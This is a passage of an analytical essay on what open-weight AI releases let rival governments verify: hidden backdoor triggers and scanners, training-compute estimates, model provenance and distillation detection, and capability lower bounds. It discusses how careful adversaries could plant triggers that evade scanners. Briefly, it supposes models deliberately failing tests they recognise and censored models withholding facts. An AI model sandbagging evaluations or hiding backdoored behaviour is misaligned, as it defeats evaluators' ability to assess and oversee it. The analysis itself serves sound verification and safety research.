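Hughes and colleagues claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace until someone activates it. This seems too strong, since Microsoft's scanner found traces in most of its test models without any information about what the backdoors were meant to do. But all these experiments used fairly crude backdoors. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this about their own, some of which shifted the model's score on a truthfulness test by up to 10 points. A government with a large laboratory and a reason to hide a backdoor would take more care, and it has access to the same published research as the inspector.

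### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that a rival's model does or does not contain a trigger of the kind Microsoft tested. Its scanner finds 88 per cent of such triggers and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model still has one is

(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.11.

The scan has usefully cut the government's estimate from 50 per cent to 11, but it provides almost no evidence about other kinds of trigger. A rival familiar with the scanner would choose one of those. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the method cannot certify a large frontier model.

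The government could instead monitor the model for signs that it is about to switch behaviour. The same study reports that probes like those in the censorship audits have distinguished normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models, even without examples of the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features also identified prompts containing a known trigger almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need inputs that activate the backdoor, which an inspector doesn't have. The objection is weaker for someone who monitors the model in daily use, but they would detect the backdoor only once the trigger had arrived.

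Retraining the model as a precaution is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors can survive further training, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

If the inspector finds a trigger, she still has to explain it. TrojAI's researchers found that models pick up accidental weaknesses from their training data, for instance by associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. Some developers also plant harmless triggers as fingerprints, to prove later that a model is theirs, and Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss those.

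### American claims about Chinese models

American officials have made broad claims about hidden behaviour in Chinese models. Two House committees opened an investigation in April 2026 into the use of these models by Airbnb and the coding company Anysphere. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said at the time that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to his committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The two committees published their report on 20 November. The fifth finding in the House Homeland Security Committee's version is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to ban the models from federal systems.

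The finding is true of triggers in general, as the arithmetic above shows, but it applies equally to American models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and supposes that any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. Neither his account of the security risks nor Yeni Şafak's mentions a deliberate trigger in a Chinese model. The report's classified annex may contain more, but other governments haven't seen it, so they can't check its evidence.

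The committees also drew on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 8 September. The NSA's title for it refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) summarises the advisory similarly. The allegation is about how the companies obtained their models' abilities, so even if it is entirely true, it is not evidence that anyone planted a trigger.

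CrowdStrike's tests of political terms in coding requests come closest to a public example. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggests in its title that the flaws in DeepSeek's code may be deliberate, though CrowdStrike thought that unlikely.

Open weights would make a stronger accusation easy to check. An American agency that found a trigger could publish it with the hash of the model's file, and a laboratory in Beijing or Nairobi with enough chips could try it on its own copy the same day. No agency has published such a trigger, but this is weak evidence that the models are clean, since an agency might keep a trigger secret or might have searched and missed it. Users can limit the damage a trigger could do. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Chinese models, told the committees that it treats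 the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files' hashes.

### Open and closed models compared

Inspecting a model's weights can reveal a hidden trigger, and sometimes prove its existence to a sceptic, but it cannot show that a model has none. A ban on hidden triggers in an AI agreement could therefore be enforced only against triggers that someone had found.

Outsiders are even less able to search a closed model. Microsoft's scanner and weight analysis both need the model's files, which a programming interface does not provide. A Chinese institute worried about GPT-5.5 could do little more than send prompts and read the replies, and OpenAI could see the prompts. The institute would be in a similar position to the examiner in Goldwasser and colleagues' more general proof, in which an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier.

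The holder of an open model also keeps the weights, so a holder who finds no trigger in 2026 can scan the same weights again if someone invents a better scanner in 2030.

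## What a released model shows about its size, training and origins

Some rules on AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. To check whether a rival's open model falls under such a rule, a state would need to know how large the model is and how much text it was trained on. The model's files show its size, but the state has to rely on the developer's report for the amount of text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is an example.

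| How an outsider knows | Facts about DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Reads them from the files | 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of them active for each token; 61 layers; the number format |
| Infers them from tests | Kinship with other published models; some of the training text |
| Takes DeepSeek's word | 14.8 trillion training tokens; 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips; a cost of $5.576 million; any failed runs |

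### Counting the weights

A common file format for models begins with a list of every block of weights, including its name, number format and dimensions (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). An examiner can therefore count the weights without running the model. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3's blocks to calculate a total of 671 billion weights.

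V3 uses only a small part of these weights at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. According to the configuration file that comes with the weights, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 such experts and choose eight for each token. They also have one shared expert that processes every token. Each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or about 44 million. With the nine active experts and the parts that always run, each of these layers uses about 585 million weights per token. The other three layers use about 583 million each, and the final step, which chooses the next token, uses 927 million:

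58 × 585 million + 3 × 583 million + 927 million ≈ 36.6 billion.

The files therefore support DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion.

### Estimating the training compute

For each token in the training text, a model performs about two operations per active weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. If *N* is the number of active weights and *D* the number of training tokens, the total number of operations is roughly

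*C* = 6*ND*.

Developers use this rule themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it and leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which came to about 2 per cent of the total in its case. For V3,

*C* = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The files confirm the parameter count, *N*, but not the number of training tokens, *D*. Willison, in *deepseek v3*, remarks that the 14.8 trillion tokens are "not otherwise documented". The compute estimate, *C*, is proportional to *D*, so if DeepSeek had used 20 per cent more tokens than reported, the compute would also be 20 per cent higher.

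Examiners can't determine from a model's weights how much text it was trained on, because most documents affect the weights too little to detect. They can show that a particular document was probably in the training data, because a model usually predicts text it was trained on more accurately than similar text it hasn't seen. It may also reproduce some of its training text word for word, as GLM-5.3 did with open-source code.

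She can compare *D* with the 2.788 million chip hours that DeepSeek reported. That is about 10^10 seconds, so each chip would have performed about 327 trillion useful operations a second. Willison also gives Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip hours to train on 15 trillion tokens. Llama uses all its weights for every token, so the same calculation gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 328 trillion a second for each chip. Meta used H100 chips, and DeepSeek's H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek's figures are therefore quite plausible.

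If the chip-hours DeepSeek reported are true, they also limit how much computation the training could have used. An H800 performs at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so even chips that never idled could not have done more than about 2 × 10^25 operations in that time. But DeepSeek reported both the hours and the number of training tokens. A developer that wanted to hide half its training could halve both figures, and they would still be consistent with each other.

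The cost is the least reliable of the reported numbers, because DeepSeek multiplied the chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It doesn't include earlier experiments or the price of buying the chips.

### Checking a limit on training compute

The missing proof matters more the closer a model is to the limit. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that export rules China drafted in October 2026 use a threshold of 10^26 operations. V3 would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach it, 30 times what DeepSeek reported, so an inspector could safely conclude that V3 was below that limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. V3 would have reached that threshold with 45 trillion tokens, only three times the reported figure, and the release alone can't rule out that many.

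Estimates of training compute have less room for error with newer models. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the higher threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights, according to NVIDIA, so each extra trillion training tokens adds about 3 × 10^23 operations.

6*ND* also leaves out computing that a rule might be meant to cover. It counts only one training run of one model, excluding failed runs. DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens don't include post-training either. DeepSeek says it taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the output of its R1 models, so the computing behind R1 contributed to V3. A developer could also train a very large model in secret and publish only a small one that learned from it. The small model's files wouldn't show how large the secret one was.

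A limit on the total number of weights would be far easier to check, since anyone can count them. But as ChinaTalk points out, developers choose that number and could design models to stay just below the limit.

### Finding a model's parent

A company can also take someone else's model and train it a little further. If it reports only the tokens it used for that further training, the estimate leaves out nearly all the computing that went into the model. An inspector therefore needs to know whether a model was built from another one.

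The configuration file alone is sometimes enough to show which model a release was built on. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it presented as Japan's largest high-performance model and developed with support from a government programme. Rakuten (2026) credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming DeepSeek, but it gives the model's size as 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active, the same as DeepSeek-V3. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了* reports that Japanese users became suspicious when the model set out China's claim to the disputed Senkaku Islands alongside Japan's. They opened the configuration file and found DeepSeek V3 listed there. Rakuten then added DeepSeek's copyright notice, which it had left out.

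Rakuten was free to build on V3, whose licence allows commercial use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that two other national projects, Singapore's Sea-Lion and a model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja, are based on Alibaba's Qwen.

A matching configuration file doesn't prove that one model was built from another, because a company can copy an architecture and train its own weights from scratch. A company that did copy the weights can also edit the file to hide this. In Rakuten's case the added copyright notice leaves little doubt, but an inspector facing a more careful company would have to compare the weights.

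The simplest comparison treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two models that start from different random weights score near 0 even if they have the same architecture and learn similar skills. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

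This comparison fails if the models have different dimensions or if someone has disguised the copy. For example, a developer can reorder the units inside a layer, along with the weights that connect them, without changing any of the model's answers. Other measures still work after such changes. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which control how the model relates tokens to one another. It then compares how this spread changes from the first layer to the last in each model.

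On that measure, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued over the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. The result is suspicious, but a correlation between two short curves is much weaker evidence than a cosine of 0.998.

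Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines four kinds of comparison and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, checking each against eight possible parents. It found all 13 true parents and produced no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 3 per cent. The test set contained ordinary models, and they warn that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that once seemed robust.

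The tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes on a laptop, so almost any government could check whether a rival's open model descends from another published one. It cannot show descent from a closed model, because there are no public weights to compare.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, leaves no such mark. The distilled model inherits none of the other model's weights, so *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts the two as unrelated when it tests methods of tracing descent. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee writes that major Chinese developers collected other models' answers through "proxy networks and fraudulent accounts".

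An examiner has to look instead for signs that the suspected student model predicts the teacher's writing unusually well. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the evidence an inspector would have, which is the student's weights and hosted access to the teacher, but they tested their method only on image models. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) study language models in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. One member of that team works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying.

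Rawat and colleagues found that a student's predictions alone are misleading, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy. They therefore compare the student with an earlier model from the same family, which they call the reference. Let ℓ*S* be the student's average prediction error per token on a teacher's answer, and ℓ*R* the reference's error on the same answer. The score is

*f* = ℓ*R* − ℓ*S*.

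If the reference's error is 1.0 and the student's is 0.8, the score is 0.2. The teacher with the highest score is the most likely one.

This works very well when the true teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small student models themselves and identified each one's teacher from four candidates. They also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven published models, from ten candidates. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

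An inspector has a harder task because she doesn't know whether the model had a teacher at all, so she needs a threshold above which a score counts as evidence. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, they detected 13 of the 19 cases with no false positives. They still detected 13 when they set it without any students of the teacher in question. But when they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of the 19 cases. A government investigating a new model would often have a list that lacks the true teacher.

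The method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they identified none of the seven published student models. OpenAI's o1 does not show its original reasoning, so the method is least reliable for the kind of model that American companies say Chinese developers copied.

Rawat and colleagues found some signs of o1 in DeepSeek-R1. Their method ranked o1 near the top of the possible teachers, along with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. They also tested for o1's tendency to use unusual characters, by comparing how well a model predicts o1's text with those characters and with plain codes in their place. The gap was 0.94 for R1, but only 0.06 to 0.07 for models they had trained on o1's answers. Such a large difference suggests that something else contributed to R1's gap. The reference for R1 was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model,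 and the two differed in many ways besides a possible teacher.

The same method ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Rawat and colleagues call all their findings about disputed models preliminary, and they consider this one highly uncertain because no suitable earlier OpenAI model is public. An American official who relied on the R1 result would struggle to explain why the gpt-oss result should not count against OpenAI.

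Even a reliable match would not show how the developer got the text. The developer could have bought a dataset, collected answers that users had posted online, or trained on the output of a second model that had learned from the first. The main evidence for the charge that it used fraudulent accounts is in the American companies' records of who sent which requests, so publishing a Chinese model's weights does not let Beijing or anyone else check that charge.

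## Capabilities that a released model does not show

On 8 July 2026 CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The model reached 21 per cent of the milestones in ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model, and reported a score of 54 per cent. CAISI had tested the published file competently, but its result did not show how much better Z.ai's next version would be.

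### Why a release gives only a lower bound

A developer builds many models, and several versions of each, but publishes only some of them. Let *B* be the set of everything it has built, *P* the set it has published, and *s*(*m*) the ability of model *m* at some task. Every published model is also one that the developer has, so

max *s*(*m*) over *P* ≤ max *s*(*m*) over *B*.

An outside tester can estimate the capabilities of a released model, but a rival government usually wants to know those of the developer's best model, which could be greater by any amount.

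The tester's score also tends to fall below the released model's true ability, because her tools, prompts and budget are unlikely to be the best possible. But a model that has memorised the answers can score above its true ability, in which case the score is not a lower bound. Private tests are therefore a safer basis for a lower bound than public ones.

A released model sets a lower bound on the capability its developer has, which may differ from what the developer can build itself. Rakuten's largest model was about as capable as DeepSeek-V3, but most of that ability seems to have come from DeepSeek's weights.

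Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Suppose the best public American and Chinese models score *A* and *C*, and developers in the two countries privately hold models that are better by *x* and *y*. The true gap is

(*A* + *x*) − (*C* + *y*) = (*A* − *C*) + (*x* − *y*).

The public gap, *A* − *C*, could overstate or understate the real gap, depending on which side withholds more capability. Estimates in months can be wrong in the same way. The British AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. A comparison that includes unreleased American models but only released Chinese ones will tend to exaggerate China's lag.

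### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Three groups tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in July. CAISI and UK AISI both found it about as good as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. Irregular, which ran the weights on its own machines, reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model did best on short technical tasks and could write its own exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack.

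Z.ai's model card for the next version, *GLM-5.3*, states that "every gain comes from post-training". It gives these scores for the two models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on Chrome) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (building attacks), two hours per task | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |

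The model became only slightly better at finding flaws, but its score on ExploitBench, which measures how well it exploits them, more than doubled from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. If every ExploitBench milestone were equally hard, its odds of reaching one would have risen by a factor of 3.7. That is about 230 points on CAISI's scale, more than the 200-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

Part of the ExploitBench gain might come from the scoring. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai pooled the model's results across three revisions of each task, and the card does not explain how Z.ai obtained the GLM-5.2 figure. The GLM-5.2 figure, however, agrees with the 21 and 24 per cent that the government institutes measured.

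Later tests by others leave little doubt that the improvement was large. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost as good as Mythos Preview at complete attacks, and CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open model. GLM-5.3 also improved at ordinary programming. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

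*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how Z.ai achieved those gains. The company gave GLM-5.2 more post-training in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, where the model attempted tasks and received rewards for success. Z.ai's staff could not build enough of these workspaces themselves, so they had AI agents build some. The staff deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but its skill at exploiting the flaws grew well beyond what they had aimed for.

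The July testers could not have known whether this training was already under way or how well it would work. According to the model card, cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", so Z.ai did not know how well the training would work either. Even frank answers from Z.ai's engineers in early July might not have produced a forecast near 54 per cent, so secrecy explains only part of what the testers missed.

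The model's size gave no warning either. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights, the same as GLM-5.2. An inspector who estimated training compute from the number of weights and initial training tokens would have got the same answer for both, because that estimate leaves out post-training.

An institute with the weights could have done some post-training of its own on GLM-5.2 to see how much the model improved. This would have given a better idea of what Z.ai could soon build than tests of the unmodified model, but it would have required a large supply of training tasks and left the institute with a more dangerous model to guard. Neither government institute reported doing so. CAISI tested the model with its trained-in safeguards in place and tried no modified versions, while UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance.

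Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Meanwhile, subscribers could use the model through the company's service, and selected security partners had wider access under controlled conditions. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. During those two weeks, anyone who judged Z.ai by its best downloadable flagship would have put its exploit-building ability at less than half its actual level. They could have learned of the higher figure from the company's announcement, but they could not have checked it against the weights.

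### Models that developers keep closed

Alibaba's Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open models, but Alibaba often does not publish the weights of its largest models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces this pattern to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, Alibaba's first major model without published weights. In spring 2026, the company launched three more closed models within three days, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. It promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" but reserved the most capable ones for paying customers.

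Alibaba has not been consistent about releasing its models' weights. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, Qwen-3.7 was closed, but in July Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without the weights and said that smaller versions would follow. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests.

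A foreign institute can still test a closed flagship through Alibaba's service, so it does not have to rely on the smaller open models for a lower bound on Alibaba's capabilities. But Alibaba would see the questions and could withdraw access. Jordamøn attributes the earlier closures to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. A company that wanted more paying customers would also withhold its flagship, so a closed flagship is weak evidence of a dangerous ability.

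Some models are not on general sale. Anthropic makes Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations for defensive security work, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview and the publicly released Opus 4.8 for comparison. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 38. On PortBench, the private test of rewriting software, they scored 80 and 61. Someone who judged Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would have greatly underestimated the company's capabilities.

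There is no comparable evidence for military versions. None of these accounts of Chinese releases describes one, and a defence ministry that had one would have little reason to publish its scores. But the GLM case shows that a military laboratory would not need to train a large model from scratch. It could post-train a published model on its own tasks and secret data, and the public file would stay the same.

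### Hosted versions and stronger elicitation

A developer may also run a version of a model on its own servers that differs from the published file. CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 partly to avoid such differences. A host can add filters that make a model safer, or better tools and faster chips that make it more useful. Z.ai said it kept the most sensitive exploit features of GLM-5.3 for vetted partners, so ordinary users of the service would not have seen everything the model could do.

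Speed can matter as much as skill when a task has a time limit. In Z.ai's ExploitGym tests, Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks with a two-hour limit per task and 70 with a six-hour limit. If a host could run K3 three times as fast, the model should solve roughly 70 tasks with the two-hour limit. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it says runs two to three times as fast as the standard one. A foreign institute testing the same weights on slower hardware could therefore measure weaker performance.

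The K3 result is also the clearest example of stronger elicitation, because allowing more time, with no other change, nearly doubled the number of successes. GLM-5.2 gained much less, going from 29 to 39. A tester therefore can't correct for a short time limit by adding a fixed percentage to every model's score. She has to raise the limit for each model until its score stops improving, which may cost more than her institute can afford. The developer has usually spent months learning which prompts, tools and settings suit its model.

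Even with a generous budget, testers will underestimate a model that holds back. A model may hold back because of its training. In a March 2026 study by Casademunt and colleagues, a censored Qwen model withheld most of the facts that it gave after retraining. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognised 30 per cent of tasks as tests and deliberately failed all of those, its measured success rate would be 0.7 times the true rate, so a true rate of 34 per cent would be measured as about 24 per cent.

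There is no sign that GLM-5.2 failed tests on purpose to hide an ability. Z.ai's own figure for the model was close to CAISI's, although a model that hides an ability might also hide it from its developer. In joint tests in July 2025, the safety institutes found agents that seemed to notice they were in a simulation, but this does not show that the agents failed on purpose.

### Deliberately weakened releases

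In autumn 2026, Chinese developers began removing offensive cyber skills from models before publishing them, after the government proposed limits on exports of such technology. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material in both its training text and its practice tasks. It removed this material and kept the general programming tasks.

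Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unrestricted version scored 90.5 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while the public version scored 81.0 per cent and so failed twice as often. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures, and fully verifying them would require access to the unrestricted version. Moonshot did not release this stronger model, and outsiders know about it only because the company chose to mention it.

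Weakening the public version of a model can change how its developer ranks against others. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Moonshot's results for several models on what appears to be the same internal test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, higher than the public K3.1 Pro but lower than the unrestricted version. An observer who compared only the public models would conclude that DeepSeek was ahead of Moonshot at hacking, although Moonshot's own figures put its unrestricted model ahead.

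K3.1 Pro is "weakened" only in comparison with its unrestricted version, and it is still far better at building exploits than K3. Moonshot made it by giving K3 more post-training and replacing some of its attention layers. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, while UK AISI and CAISI measured 32 per cent for K3 in July. As with GLM-5.2, the next release exceeded the institutes' result within months, even though the developer was trying to limit this ability.

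Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and a safety report later. It said the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments, and it limited the model's cyber training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, reports that the company left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. The Straits Times article of the same title adds reverse engineering to the list. UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks test reverse engineering and exploitation, so Hy4 would probably do badly on them. A low score would show that Tencent had left out this training, but Tencent might still be able to provide it.

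These measures probably make the models safer to publish. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, though no method can eliminate the risk. But the same measures make the models less useful for monitoring their developers.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that a developer has or lacks some dangerous ability. If developers nearly always publish their best work, a developer with the ability might publish a model without it only 10 per cent of the time. When the government tests the developer's new model and doesn't find the ability, the chance that the developer has it anyway is

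(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

Now suppose that weakening is common, and a developer with the ability removes it before publication 80 per cent of the time. The same clean test leaves a chance of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

The test has hardly changed the government's mind. As developers behave more responsibly in this respect, observers can learn less from published models about the capabilities those developers have.

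How a developer weakens a model before release also affects what a tester can find. If the developer only trains the model to refuse, a tester with the weights can often remove the refusals and measure the capabilities they hid. If the developer instead removes relevant material from the training data, there may be little hidden capability to find. The tester could retrain the model on hacking tasks and see how fast it learns, but the result would depend on the tasks she chose, and the developer would still have the material it removed.

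She might also look for an unexplained difference between related skills. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, almost level with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but on ExploitBench it was 16 points behind. One would expect this if Moonshot had removed offensive skills from a model that was good at programming. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 58.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 100 on ExploitBench, so a model's skills can differ a great deal even when none have been removed. Without Moonshot's statement, the difference would have been weak evidence that the company had reduced K3.1 Pro's abilities.

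### What a lower bound can still prove

A released model's score gives a lower bound on its developer's capabilities, which is enough to show that the developer has crossed a threshold. Suppose an agreement forbade open models that could reach more than half of ExploitBench's milestones. GLM-5.3 would break the rule according to Z.ai's own figures, and any government with enough chips could rerun the test. GLM-5.2 would comply, but its score would not show whether Z.ai had an unreleased model that exceeded the limit.

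A single success can be enough to show that a model has a capability. K3 completed the attack on UK AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which proves that it can do so, though unreliably. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, but that is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because more time or better tools might have changed the result. The test also covered only K3, not everything Moonshot had.

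A released model sets a lower bound on what attackers can do, and defenders can use that bound without knowing the upper one. A hospital protecting its network, for example, can assume that anyone able to run the model has at least its capabilities. The bound never falls, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July it warned that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

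A limit on what developers may build is much harder to check from released models. To enforce it, a government needs an upper bound on the capabilities of a rival's best system, but published models, however many there are, provide only a lower bound. The lower bound helps mainly when a developer publishes a model that exceeds the limit. A developer that meant to break the rule could avoid detection by keeping the model private or weakening the public version.

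### The time between internal use and release

Outsiders could turn a lower bound on a developer's capabilities into a rough estimate if they knew how long developers usually use a model privately before releasing it. If ability rises by *r* points a month and developers hold their models for *L* months, their best system is about *rL* points ahead of the published one. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, ability on ExploitBench rose by roughly 115 points a month on CAISI's scale. At that pace, if a published model solved a task half the time, a private model one month ahead would solve it 66 per cent of the time.

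The accounts of these releases include neither a measurement of *L* nor the date when staff first used GLM-5.3, K3.1 Pro, Hy4 or Qwen4-Max. The public dates cover only the last stage, from the announcement to the release of the weights, which took eleven days for K3, about two weeks for GLM-5.3 and about twelve days for K3.1 Pro. An average of these times would leave out the time before the announcement, which may be much longer.

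Z.ai's models appear to have been in use before their release. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, the company published a list of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects. Axios attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so it is unclear from the list when the company began using GLM-5.3. Another model, Ox Alpha, had become popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash and released the weights. Until then, a government could have tested the model without knowing which company or even which country had produced it.

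## What an open release tells rival states about intent

Before Z.ai identified itself as the developer of Ox Alpha, a government could test the model's ability but not judge its developer's intentions. Once a government knows who published a model, it can run the weights to check whether the developer has the ability it claims, but it can't tell from them whether the developer, or the state behind it, means to cooperate.

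The model's purpose doesn't reveal intent either. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that a state can cheaply adapt a civilian model for military use, so a rival can't easily tell why the state wants it. The rival government has to reason instead from the decision to publish, and ask whether a developer with hostile or purely selfish aims would have released the model.

### Costly signals

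A hostile state can promise peace as easily as a friendly one, so promises alone prove little. A costly signal is an act that conveys intent because a party with a different intent would lose too much by doing it. An honest sender need not lose anything, because the signal depends on how much a dishonest sender would lose, as Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. They used four mechanisms from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by the political scientist Kai Quek. Quek derives the mechanisms from two questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

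| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification; accounting for the use of chips |
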